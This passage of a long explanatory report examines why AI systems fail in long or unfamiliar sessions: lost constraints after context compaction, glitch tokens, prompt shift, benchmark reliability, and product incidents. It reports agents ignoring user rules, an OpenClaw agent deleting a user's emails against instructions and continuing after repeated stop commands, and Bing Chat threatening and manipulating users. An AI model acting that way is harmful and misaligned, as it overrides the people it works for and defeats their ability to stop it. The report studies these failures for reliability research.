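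These rates are far below the 38% in *Governance Decay*, probably because these agents had less occasion to break a rule they had lost. Chen's sessions all end with a request that would break the rule, whereas an agent rebuilding a program can work for hours without needing the internet.

### Real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and to judge whether the next summary still conveyed each one. The summaries lost 19% of the constraints by this measure, or 24.5% according to a second judge.

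Summaries lost only 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. But they lost 36% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a particular file alone. Process instructions and scope exclusions are both side constraints, as the request to ask before deleting would be. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the code it has already written, but code seldom records that the user wanted to approve each deletion.

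The agent violated 7 of the 24 lost constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that had survived (19%). This difference could also be chance, and another 24 lost constraints never came up again. The sessions show that real users' constraints disappear, which the artificial histories couldn't establish, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the damage.

### Tests on newer models

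Newer models still lose useful information when they compact a history. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on compacting an agent's histories from partway through 200 tasks, reducing each to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary. Without compaction, it had solved every task in all three attempts. With the summaries, it solved 56.7% on average. It solved 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the highest rate, followed by 65.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 59.5%.

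Some of the drop from 100% came from a step limit rather than lost information. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original successful run had needed, so a slower but correct solution counted as a failure. The histories were also short, with the coding ones averaging 8,800 tokens, far below the length at which a real system would compact them.

The results by task are more informative. The table shows success rates by how far the agent had got when its history was compacted. The agent in the last column had the task and its files but neither the history nor a summary.

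| Progress at compaction | Web search | Coding | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so a later compaction can lose more of them. A coding agent's work is in its files, and by the last stage it could finish from those files alone 72% of the time. The agents in the long runs also kept their work on disk, which helps explain why their scores barely changed.

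Chen and colleagues kept the original task instruction word for word, so their test doesn't measure whether a summary would have lost the instruction's rules. Summaries can also distort an instruction that is still in the context. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) traced 35 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the user's first message throughout. In 15 of them, a summary had restated the task with a different meaning. In one case, the user asked the agent to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary restated this as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

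Such errors are likely because many prompts ask for more than a record of events. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. The model then writes its own guesses about what to do into the summary, and the agent can't distinguish them from facts. On 168 tasks with simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84% of the time with its full history, 77% with summaries, and 53% with only the most recent messages, so flawed summaries still worked much better than truncation.

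None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models have improved on older ones, which suggests that these three would write better summaries, but nobody has shown that they reliably keep a rule stated once at the start of a long session.

### Why the losses vary so much

The share of constraints that survived ranged from 17% in the inserted-constraint tests to 81% in the real coding sessions. Model strength explains part of the gap. GPT-5.4-mini kept far more constraints than the small open-weight models did, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept far more than GPT-5.3-Codex on the same programs. But survival also depends on the type of history, since GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in research histories and under 7% in stitched chats.

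The studies also count survival differently. For the inserted constraints, the judge looked for an explicit instruction that would still apply to the session. For the real sessions, a constraint counted if the summary clearly implied it. Many of those constraints described the product, so a summary of the work would convey them without quoting the user.

The harness may matter most in whether rules survive compaction. Salle and colleagues' harness replaced the first message, including its rules, while the one in *CompAct-Bench* always kept it. OpenAI's compaction, described earlier, keeps every user message. Claude Code also reloads some material from disk. According to Anthropic, rules in a project's main instruction file persist, but compaction summarises away rules that apply only to certain folders. Whether a rule survives can therefore depend on where the user wrote it.

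Task progress depends mainly on whether the agent can recover lost information from its files. It usually can't recover side constraints this way unless someone has saved them there. A benchmark that scores only the finished product will miss most of that loss.

### Storing rules outside the summary

Asking for better summaries only partly prevents the loss of user constraints. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every lasting user constraint, retention in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

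Their alternative stores lasting instructions separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction meant to last. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the harness attaches after every summary. The list is never compacted, so it can't degrade over repeated rounds. Retention rose to 90% for the chats, 94% for tool use and 95% for research, and the model took the compliant action 93% to 96% of the time. Reading all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

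These figures may be optimistic for everyday use. The test constraints were explicitly worded to apply for the rest of the session, which is what the extractor looks for, and real users are often vaguer. Retention also doesn't penalise an extractor for recording too much, though a passing remark recorded on the list could restrict the agent for the rest of the session. As the team describes it, the extractor only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws would stay there unless the harness could remove it.

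In *Governance Decay*, Chen tested a similar remedy that restores known rules word for word after each compaction. It cut violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. But the rules in that test were short and explicit, and the agents nearly always followed a rule they could see. In the inbox test, gpt-oss-120b still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had restated the rule. A stored list leaves that risk in place because it depends on the model's compliance, which a rule enforced in code does not.

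## Tests and usage data on inputs unlike the training data

Even a short prompt can contain something that training never prepared the model for, and a single token is enough. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens it can read and write. For each token it learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. If a token hardly ever occurred in training, its embedding carries almost no information. Researchers call these glitch tokens, because including one in a prompt can make the answer badly wrong.

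### How glitch tokens arise

Most glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build it by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. They then train the model, often on different text. A string that was common in the sample gets its own token even if the model's training text almost never contains it.

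Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a code model with public tokenizer data, to a single file of Wordle solutions that included Swiss German words. Merging short tokens into longer ones also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2, for example, has the token "TheNitrome" as a by-product of the longer token "TheNitromeFan". Text with the full name uses the longer token, so "TheNitrome" hardly ever occurs.

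Two models with the same tokenizer show how much it matters whether a model and its tokenizer were trained on the same text. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on the same collection of text as the tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in it. OLMo 7B reuses that tokenizer but was trained on other text, and it has 178.

Unfamiliar input can make a model fail abruptly. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model answered a question about the game studio Nitrome sensibly. Deleting one space made the tokenizer produce "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes instead. The failure was also silent, because the model returned its answer as usual.

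Li and colleagues sorted the symptoms of 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models into five types: misspelling the token, declining the task, giving an unrelated answer, repeating the question and producing random characters. When they asked GPT-4 to repeat its glitch tokens, 72% of the failures were random characters and 24% were repeated questions or requests for clarification. Answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for answers to normal ones.

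### How researchers find them

Vocabularies can exceed 200,000 tokens, so it helps to narrow the search for tokens unused in training. Training usually updates a token's input embedding only when the token occurs. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, so the embedding of an unused token drifts towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the size (norm) of their embeddings. For models that share one set of embeddings between input and output, they instead measure how close each token is to tokens known to be unused.

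They then prompt the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt. OLMo's training data are public, so they could also compare the ranking with how often each token occurred in those data, and the two agreed closely. A test of nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone.

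Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search by the model's uncertainty instead. They ask it to repeat a token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction,

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where P(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is close to zero when the model is nearly certain, and about 4.6 when it divides its probability evenly among 100 tokens. From a starting token, the program estimates the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens by embedding, checks the eight highest and moves to the highest of those. Across ten models, it found an average of 980 glitch tokens in its first 2,000 checks, about 11% more than the best earlier method. A token that the model confidently mistakes for another would have low entropy, so this search would probably reach it late.

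### Glitch tokens in recent models

Land and Bartolo found that typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates in ten open-weight models, from 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for Mistral-7B. The rates differ mainly because the papers use different definitions, as two closely related Llama models show.

| Test | Model | Share of vocabulary |
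|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | Llama 3 8B | 0.4% |
| Fails to repeat the token exactly | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% |
| Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% |

Under the looser tests, one wrong character is a failure, and many of the tokens that fail are probably familiar ones that the model handles imprecisely. Li and colleagues used the same three tasks and found that glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three collections of instructions and chats. Tokens that common are probably not rare in the training data. One model failed on "doesn", the start of "doesn't".

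Tang and colleagues propose a repair that replaces each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. They test candidate sequences on the model and store the best one, which the software substitutes when the glitch token later appears in a prompt. The model and the user's text stay the same. In their example, a model described the icon library Fort Awesome correctly but mistook "fortawesome", without the space, for a fort-building game. The model answered correctly when the software split the string into normal tokens.

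Splitting glitch tokens into smaller pieces fixed 85.1% of them on average. Since the text and the model stayed the same, the original tokens must have contributed to the failures. This doesn't prove that those tokens were under-trained, because smaller pieces also make letters easier to spell and count. But that advantage should matter less for tokens that the models had failed to repeat, and splitting fixed almost as many of those (82.2%). On practical tasks, such as copying text and completing code identifiers, splitting raised accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens from 45.2% to 67.8%, but many failures remained.

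None of the ten models is a leading commercial one. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of endless repetition from GPT-6 and glitch text from Claude Opus 5, but symptoms alone can't show that an under-trained token was the cause.

### How real users' prompts change

Few users will type a glitch token, but a deployed model constantly gets new users and new kinds of request. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied such shifts in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations between volunteers and OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept about 479,000 opening prompts classified as English, with the models' answers, and divided them in three ways: into 12 time periods, eight groups based on when users joined and how much they wrote, and nine regions, such as California and Tokyo.

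Shift between samples of 1,000 prompts was measured with MAUVE, which compares how often similar kinds of text occur in each sample. A score near 1 means the mix is almost the same, and a score near 0 means there is very little overlap. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

They then fine-tuned three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B) on 27 sets of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts and answers, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test, using the same base model and the same amount of training. For each base model, they tested 192 combinations of training and test data with 100 prompts each, for a total of 57,600 test prompts. Both models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

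| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the mean of the three loss rates. It doesn't mean that quality fell by 73%, because a model can lose a comparison with an answer that is only slightly worse. The study gives no absolute measure of quality. The effect of time is modest, since the older model lost 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, and an equally good model would have lost 50%.

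The results for user groups and regions are surprisingly lopsided, given that both models started from the same base. Near-identical prompts may explain part of this. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they note that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so a group's training prompts could include close variants of its test prompts. A few heavy users may also account for much of a region's data. The sample prompts from Pennsylvania, for instance, include two requests for scripts about college sports.

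The size of the shift also doesn't predict the loss well. User groups differed slightly less than time periods by MAUVE, yet the loss rate for user groups was about twice as high. One reason is that the competing model in the time comparison was trained on all the prompts up to the test period, including the months used to train the older model. The competing models for user groups and regions had no such overlap.

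These results apply best to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages and then gains different customers. Developers of general-purpose models train on far more data from many kinds of user, so their training data already includes prompts from places such as Tokyo. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that they barely explored such mixtures. Even for their small models, perplexity was hardly higher on the shifted prompts than on random ones, which they attribute to the breadth of the original training.

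The evidence that users change does apply to other models, because it doesn't depend on which model they use. In a small manual review, later prompts tended to be longer and to include more formatting instructions. The comparison between earlier and later prompts is also the most relevant one for a frontier model, because its developer can't train on prompts that nobody has written yet.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

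The newest models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 136 such questions, each with three variants that change details such as names or layout but test the same skill. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team ran all 544 prompts six times on each of 18 models.

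The score estimates from those runs how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. One inconsistent prompt lowers this score a lot. If a model gets a prompt right in five of six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is one in three.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 | Expected if errors were independent |
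|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to succeed. The last column raises the single-try score to the 16th power, as in the earlier calculation for tasks with many steps. The models scored much higher than that because their errors were concentrated in a few prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time.

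Most of these failures don't seem to come from unfamiliar content. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position, and objects such as mugs and arrows are familiar. Models also didn't fail whole families, as they would if they lacked the skill. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but there were few errors on the other three.

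In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail in a well-known question and answered the original version, or it accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the team had altered. These errors are better evidence about unfamiliarity because the input resembled something common in training, but the learned answer no longer applied. The percentages are approximate because a model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the errors.

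Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of a panel of earlier models fail, so the 86% is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use. People answered 90.8% of the original versions of the questions correctly on a single try, but nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

### Games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests unfamiliarity more directly, using small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The designers exclude letters, numbers and cultural symbols, and avoid similarities with existing games. To check that two games are different enough, they test whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The score depends on how few actions the player needs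 compared with people.

People could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

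The March scores therefore didn't reflect a lasting inability to handle new games. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results also suggests that the software around a model can account for much of an apparent failure on unfamiliar input.

It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games still were in November, because the format was public before the launch. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview with three public games for development and three private ones for ranking. A developer could have trained a model on many similar games without seeing the private ones, so that each test game was new but belonged to a familiar genre. The scores could reflect such training, a general improvement in learning new rules, or both.

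The foundation believes that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which use static grid puzzles. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions could cover most of the puzzles a private test might contain.

### When the training data are secret

Gemini 3 Deep Think was almost certainly trained on ARC data. The ARC Prize Foundation's best evidence comes from the model's reasoning on a test puzzle. ARC puzzles use numbers to stand for colours, and the reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code.

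Such clues can show that material was in the training data, but a model may have trained on a puzzle without giving any sign of it. Only checking the training data could settle whether an input is out-of-distribution.

Glitch tokens allow some indirect checks of a closed model's training. Land and Bartolo asked closed models to repeat strings that were under-trained in related open models. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings typical of Llama 2, which is consistent with other evidence that it derived from Llama 2. Some strings suggested by Claude 2's tokenizer caused trouble in Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3, which seems to have a different tokenizer. This method can find under-trained tokens, but it can't show whether a model was trained on a type of contract or a style of conversation.

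For whole prompts, researchers mostly write new material and keep it private. Kelly and colleagues, for example, released only about a fifth of their prompts. A model can't have memorised the answers to new, private questions, but those questions can still closely resemble thousands of old ones. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore argues that private tests should differ in kind from the public examples, not just contain different items. Seegmiller and Preum did the fine-tuning themselves, so they knew exactly what the fine-tuning data contained, though not what the base models had already learned.

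Testers need to know less about the training data when they use altered versions of famous questions. They only have to assume that the original is common in the data, which is safe for a well-known riddle. If a model reliably solves the original but fails an equally easy version with one condition changed, that is good evidence that it depends on familiarity.

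## Documented failures in deployed products

When a product gives worse answers in long sessions, the fault may lie in the model, the harness or the serving infrastructure, meaning the computers and routing software that run the model and return its answers. Users can seldom tell which, because all three can look the same on the screen. Finding the cause requires checking the logs, which usually only the operator has. In four of the best-documented cases from 2023 to 2026, the company behind the product published an explanation. In a fifth, an agent deleted a user's email, and the explanation comes from the user.

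### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. Testers soon posted hostile or bizarre answers from it. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes a conversation in which the chatbot insisted the year was still 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user." In another, it declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and tried to persuade him that his marriage was unhappy. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter about its past errors, it denied the errors and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder, according to the agency's report, carried in NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*.

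After a week of testing, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside the intended tone. The company suspected that this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes matched the tone of the user's messages. Two days later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn.

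The published conversations document the behaviour well, but the evidence for Microsoft's explanation is weaker. The company released no comparison of short and long sessions. The Associated Press found that the chatbot became defensive after only a few questions about its past mistakes, and Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had sent similar messages to a user in India months before. Microsoft's posts also give no token counts, so outsiders can't rule out that some of these conversations had begun to overflow the context window.

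The effects of conversation length and provocation are hard to separate here. An earlier article in Fortune (2023) notes that Roose admitted trying to push the chatbot out of its comfort zone, and people who get a strange answer probably tend to keep going. In the same article, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, says a model gets further from reality the further a user leads it down a "hallucinatory path". If Scott is right, the failure was gradual and self-reinforcing. Each hostile reply stays in the conversation history and can lead to another, just as an agent's early mistakes can lead to later ones. A user who opened with an accusation might then get hostile answers within a few questions, while a more neutral conversation might take 15 questions or never turn hostile.

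Microsoft's figures on the scale of the problem mostly describe how long Bing conversations were. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reports the company's statement that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft later said that about 1% had 50 or more. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR (2023) that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among about a million testers. But if each of a million testers had held one conversation, 1% would be 10,000 conversations with at least 50 messages. The handful Mehdi described were those that somebody had published or reported, and Microsoft didn't say what share of the long conversations went wrong.

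Internal testing had missed the problem because testers didn't typically hold such long and intricate sessions, as Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. Scott's claim that a laboratory could never have discovered these things seems too strong, since a tester can easily write a 15-question conversation with an argumentative user, and the user in India had already produced one example.

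The cap doesn't test Microsoft's explanation either, because the company changed more than the session length. By early March, NPR found that the chatbot was declining many questions with a stock apology. Any fall in hostile answers could have come from the shorter sessions, the refusals or both.

### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations, 2025–2026

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in longer ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT may correctly give a crisis hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but much later in the same conversation it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. On the same day, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT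 had contributed to his death.

As a conversation gets longer, the input contains more text besides the message that should trigger a careful answer. The model's parameters don't change during the conversation, so "degrade" can't mean that its training wears off. Attention may spread more thinly over the added text, or the model may continue a pattern set by its earlier replies. A harness that dropped the oldest messages would produce a similar failure by removing the user's first mention of suicide. OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour and didn't discuss these possibilities.

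The admission is credible because the company had good reason not to volunteer such a weakness. But it did not say how often the failure happens, how long a conversation must be before it starts, or how models compare. It also said that the software that checks ChatGPT's answers and blocks unsafe ones sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. A harmful answer in a long conversation could therefore have reached the user partly because of this separate fault, which is unrelated to length.

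Nine months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported improvements after new training and other changes. OpenAI ran ChatGPT through simulated high-risk conversations and counted how often it gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, this measure improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests where the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

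OpenAI gave no starting scores, but the 50% gain in safe responses on the long suicide and self-harm tests limits how high that starting score could have been. If the share of safe responses rose by half, it started at 67% or lower, because the new share can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it started at 50% or lower. Either way, the earlier version failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these tests. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so this isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

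The tests measure whether the model recognises that earlier messages have changed the meaning of a later request. This is slightly different from the weakness OpenAI described in August, which was that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. To show that effect, a tester would have to send the same risky message on, say, the second turn and the two-hundredth, and compare the answers. The May results don't include that comparison, so they don't show how much of the weakness came from length or how much of it the update removed.

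### Claude on the wrong servers, August–September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain of worse answers. Complaints increased through the month, and by the end of August the company had opened an investigation. It found three separate faults, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Anthropic had set up servers for a planned context window of a million tokens on its Claude Sonnet 4 model. From 5 August, its routing software sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers sent many more short requests to the long-context servers.

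| Service | Share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, at first | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's own, worst hour (31 August) | 16% |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% |

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is much higher than the 0.8% rate per request, partly because a coding agent sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. The errors were not independent, however, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so follow-up messages usually go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had whole conversations on the wrong servers while others noticed nothing, and their public reports contradicted one another.

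Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones. The cause may be a fixed setting for stretching token positions, which can lower a model's scores on short inputs. But Anthropic has not said how it extended Sonnet 4's context window, and another difference between the servers could equally be responsible.

Anthropic's usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group of users, did not catch the fault. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task can still succeed after a poor step. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. As a hypothetical example, suppose the right servers answer 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 70%. Sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers lowers the average by 0.08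 points, and sending 16% lowers it by 1.6 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.3 points, so noise could hide either drop. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers would have missed the fault however many requests were misrouted.

Engineers also had trouble tracing the complaints to their cause. Anthropic's privacy rules limit which conversations its staff can read, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The other two faults added to the confusion: one, starting on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine traffic change.

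Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and had extended the fix to its own products and Google Cloud by 16 September. The misrouting is well established because the company could count the requests in its own records, though outsiders can't check those records. Anthropic didn't report how much worse the misrouted answers were, or how many of the complaints each of the three faults caused.

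### Claude Code's discarded reasoning, March–April 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive and often chose odd tools. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes. Two were deliberate changes that turned out badly. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and added an instruction to keep answers short on 16 April. The third was a bug in how the harness managed its history.

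Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so later turns include a record of why the model made each edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed input, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but deletes it after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, the company released a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because the model would have to reprocess the whole history anyway, Claude Code would first clear old reasoning, once, to shorten the request.

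Because of the bug, once a session had been idle for an hour, the harness also cleared reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the harness dropped even the reasoning from the current task. The model's context still included its past actions, but less and less of the reasoning behind them.

This could happen even when the session was far from the limit of its context window. A programmer could return from a long lunch to an agent that behaved as though its history had overflowed, with no error message. Because the bug changed the history on every turn, it also prevented the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

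The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, two levels of software tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, which tests seldom include. A test that resumed an idle session could still have missed the bug if it checked only the first reply, because the change was meant to clear the reasoning once. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. The display change unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff could miss it even when they tested the public version.

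The complaints were also hard to interpret because Anthropic had started investigating reports of poor quality in early March, before this bug existed, and at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the discarded reasoning, and it released a fix on 10 April. Afterwards, it had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

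Anthropic names the affected models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but does not say what share of users or sessions was affected or how much worse the work became. It does report that the instruction about short answers lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation. The public evidence for the discarded reasoning consists of a clear mechanism and symptoms that fit it.

### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can manage email, calendars and messages. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had tried it for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before pointing it at her real one in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it began deleting emails anyway.

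The screenshots Willison describes show the agent running commands to find and trash old messages. One command, labelled a "nuclear option", was for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The commands continued until she ran to the computer and ended the process.

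According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible, since the laboratory version of her case also produced unauthorised deletions only after compaction. But that experiment used a different model and harness, and nobody has published the summary Yue's agent was working from. TechCrunch said in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox.

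Losing the first instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Those messages were new, and compaction is unlikely to have removed them within seconds. The harness may have held them until the current run of commands finished, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A log of what the model received after 6:00 p.m. would show which happened. The difference matters because even a model that always obeys stop messages can't act on them until the harness delivers them.

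Accounts of the damage differ. Çıtak's *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports hundreds. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, and cites a single press report. All of these accounts seem to come from Yue's own posts, so the two database entries and several articles aren't independent confirmation.

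Fortune (2026) and others report that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as saying she had grown overconfident because the routine had worked on the toy inbox for so long. If compaction was the cause, those weeks of success were no evidence that the routine would work on the larger inbox, because a small inbox never fills the context window and so never triggers compaction.

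### Complaints about Codex

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have also complained about falling quality. Tibo and the Codex team investigated and reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that they had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They blamed a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. If compaction leads people to run longer sessions, for instance, they will encounter more length-related failures even when the model and software stay the same.

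Complaints returned with a newer model, Astra. According to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), Tibo, the product lead for OpenAI Codex, announced on 12 September 2026 that the team had worked with some users to find and fix several defects behind reports of Astra's poor quality. This confirms that those users had noticed a real problem, but determining how much each defect contributed, and whether any involved long histories, would require measurements with and without each defect.

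Faults are easier to handle when they are visible, as an earlier one in Codex shows. In June 2026, compaction became slow for some users, and OpenAI recorded the delay on its public status page as *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026). Any operator can time compactions automatically, but timing would not have revealed a fault that left out users' instructions without slowing compaction.

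### Sorting the cases by cause

None of the five main cases produced an error message when the fault occurred, so all were silent in the sense used here. They differ in how suddenly the fault began and in what eventually revealed it.

| Case | Most likely source | Onset | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Model's behaviour at length, together with provocation | Apparently gradual | Hostile answers that users published |
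| ChatGPT's safeguards | Model's behaviour at length | Gradual, by OpenAI's description | OpenAI doesn't say |
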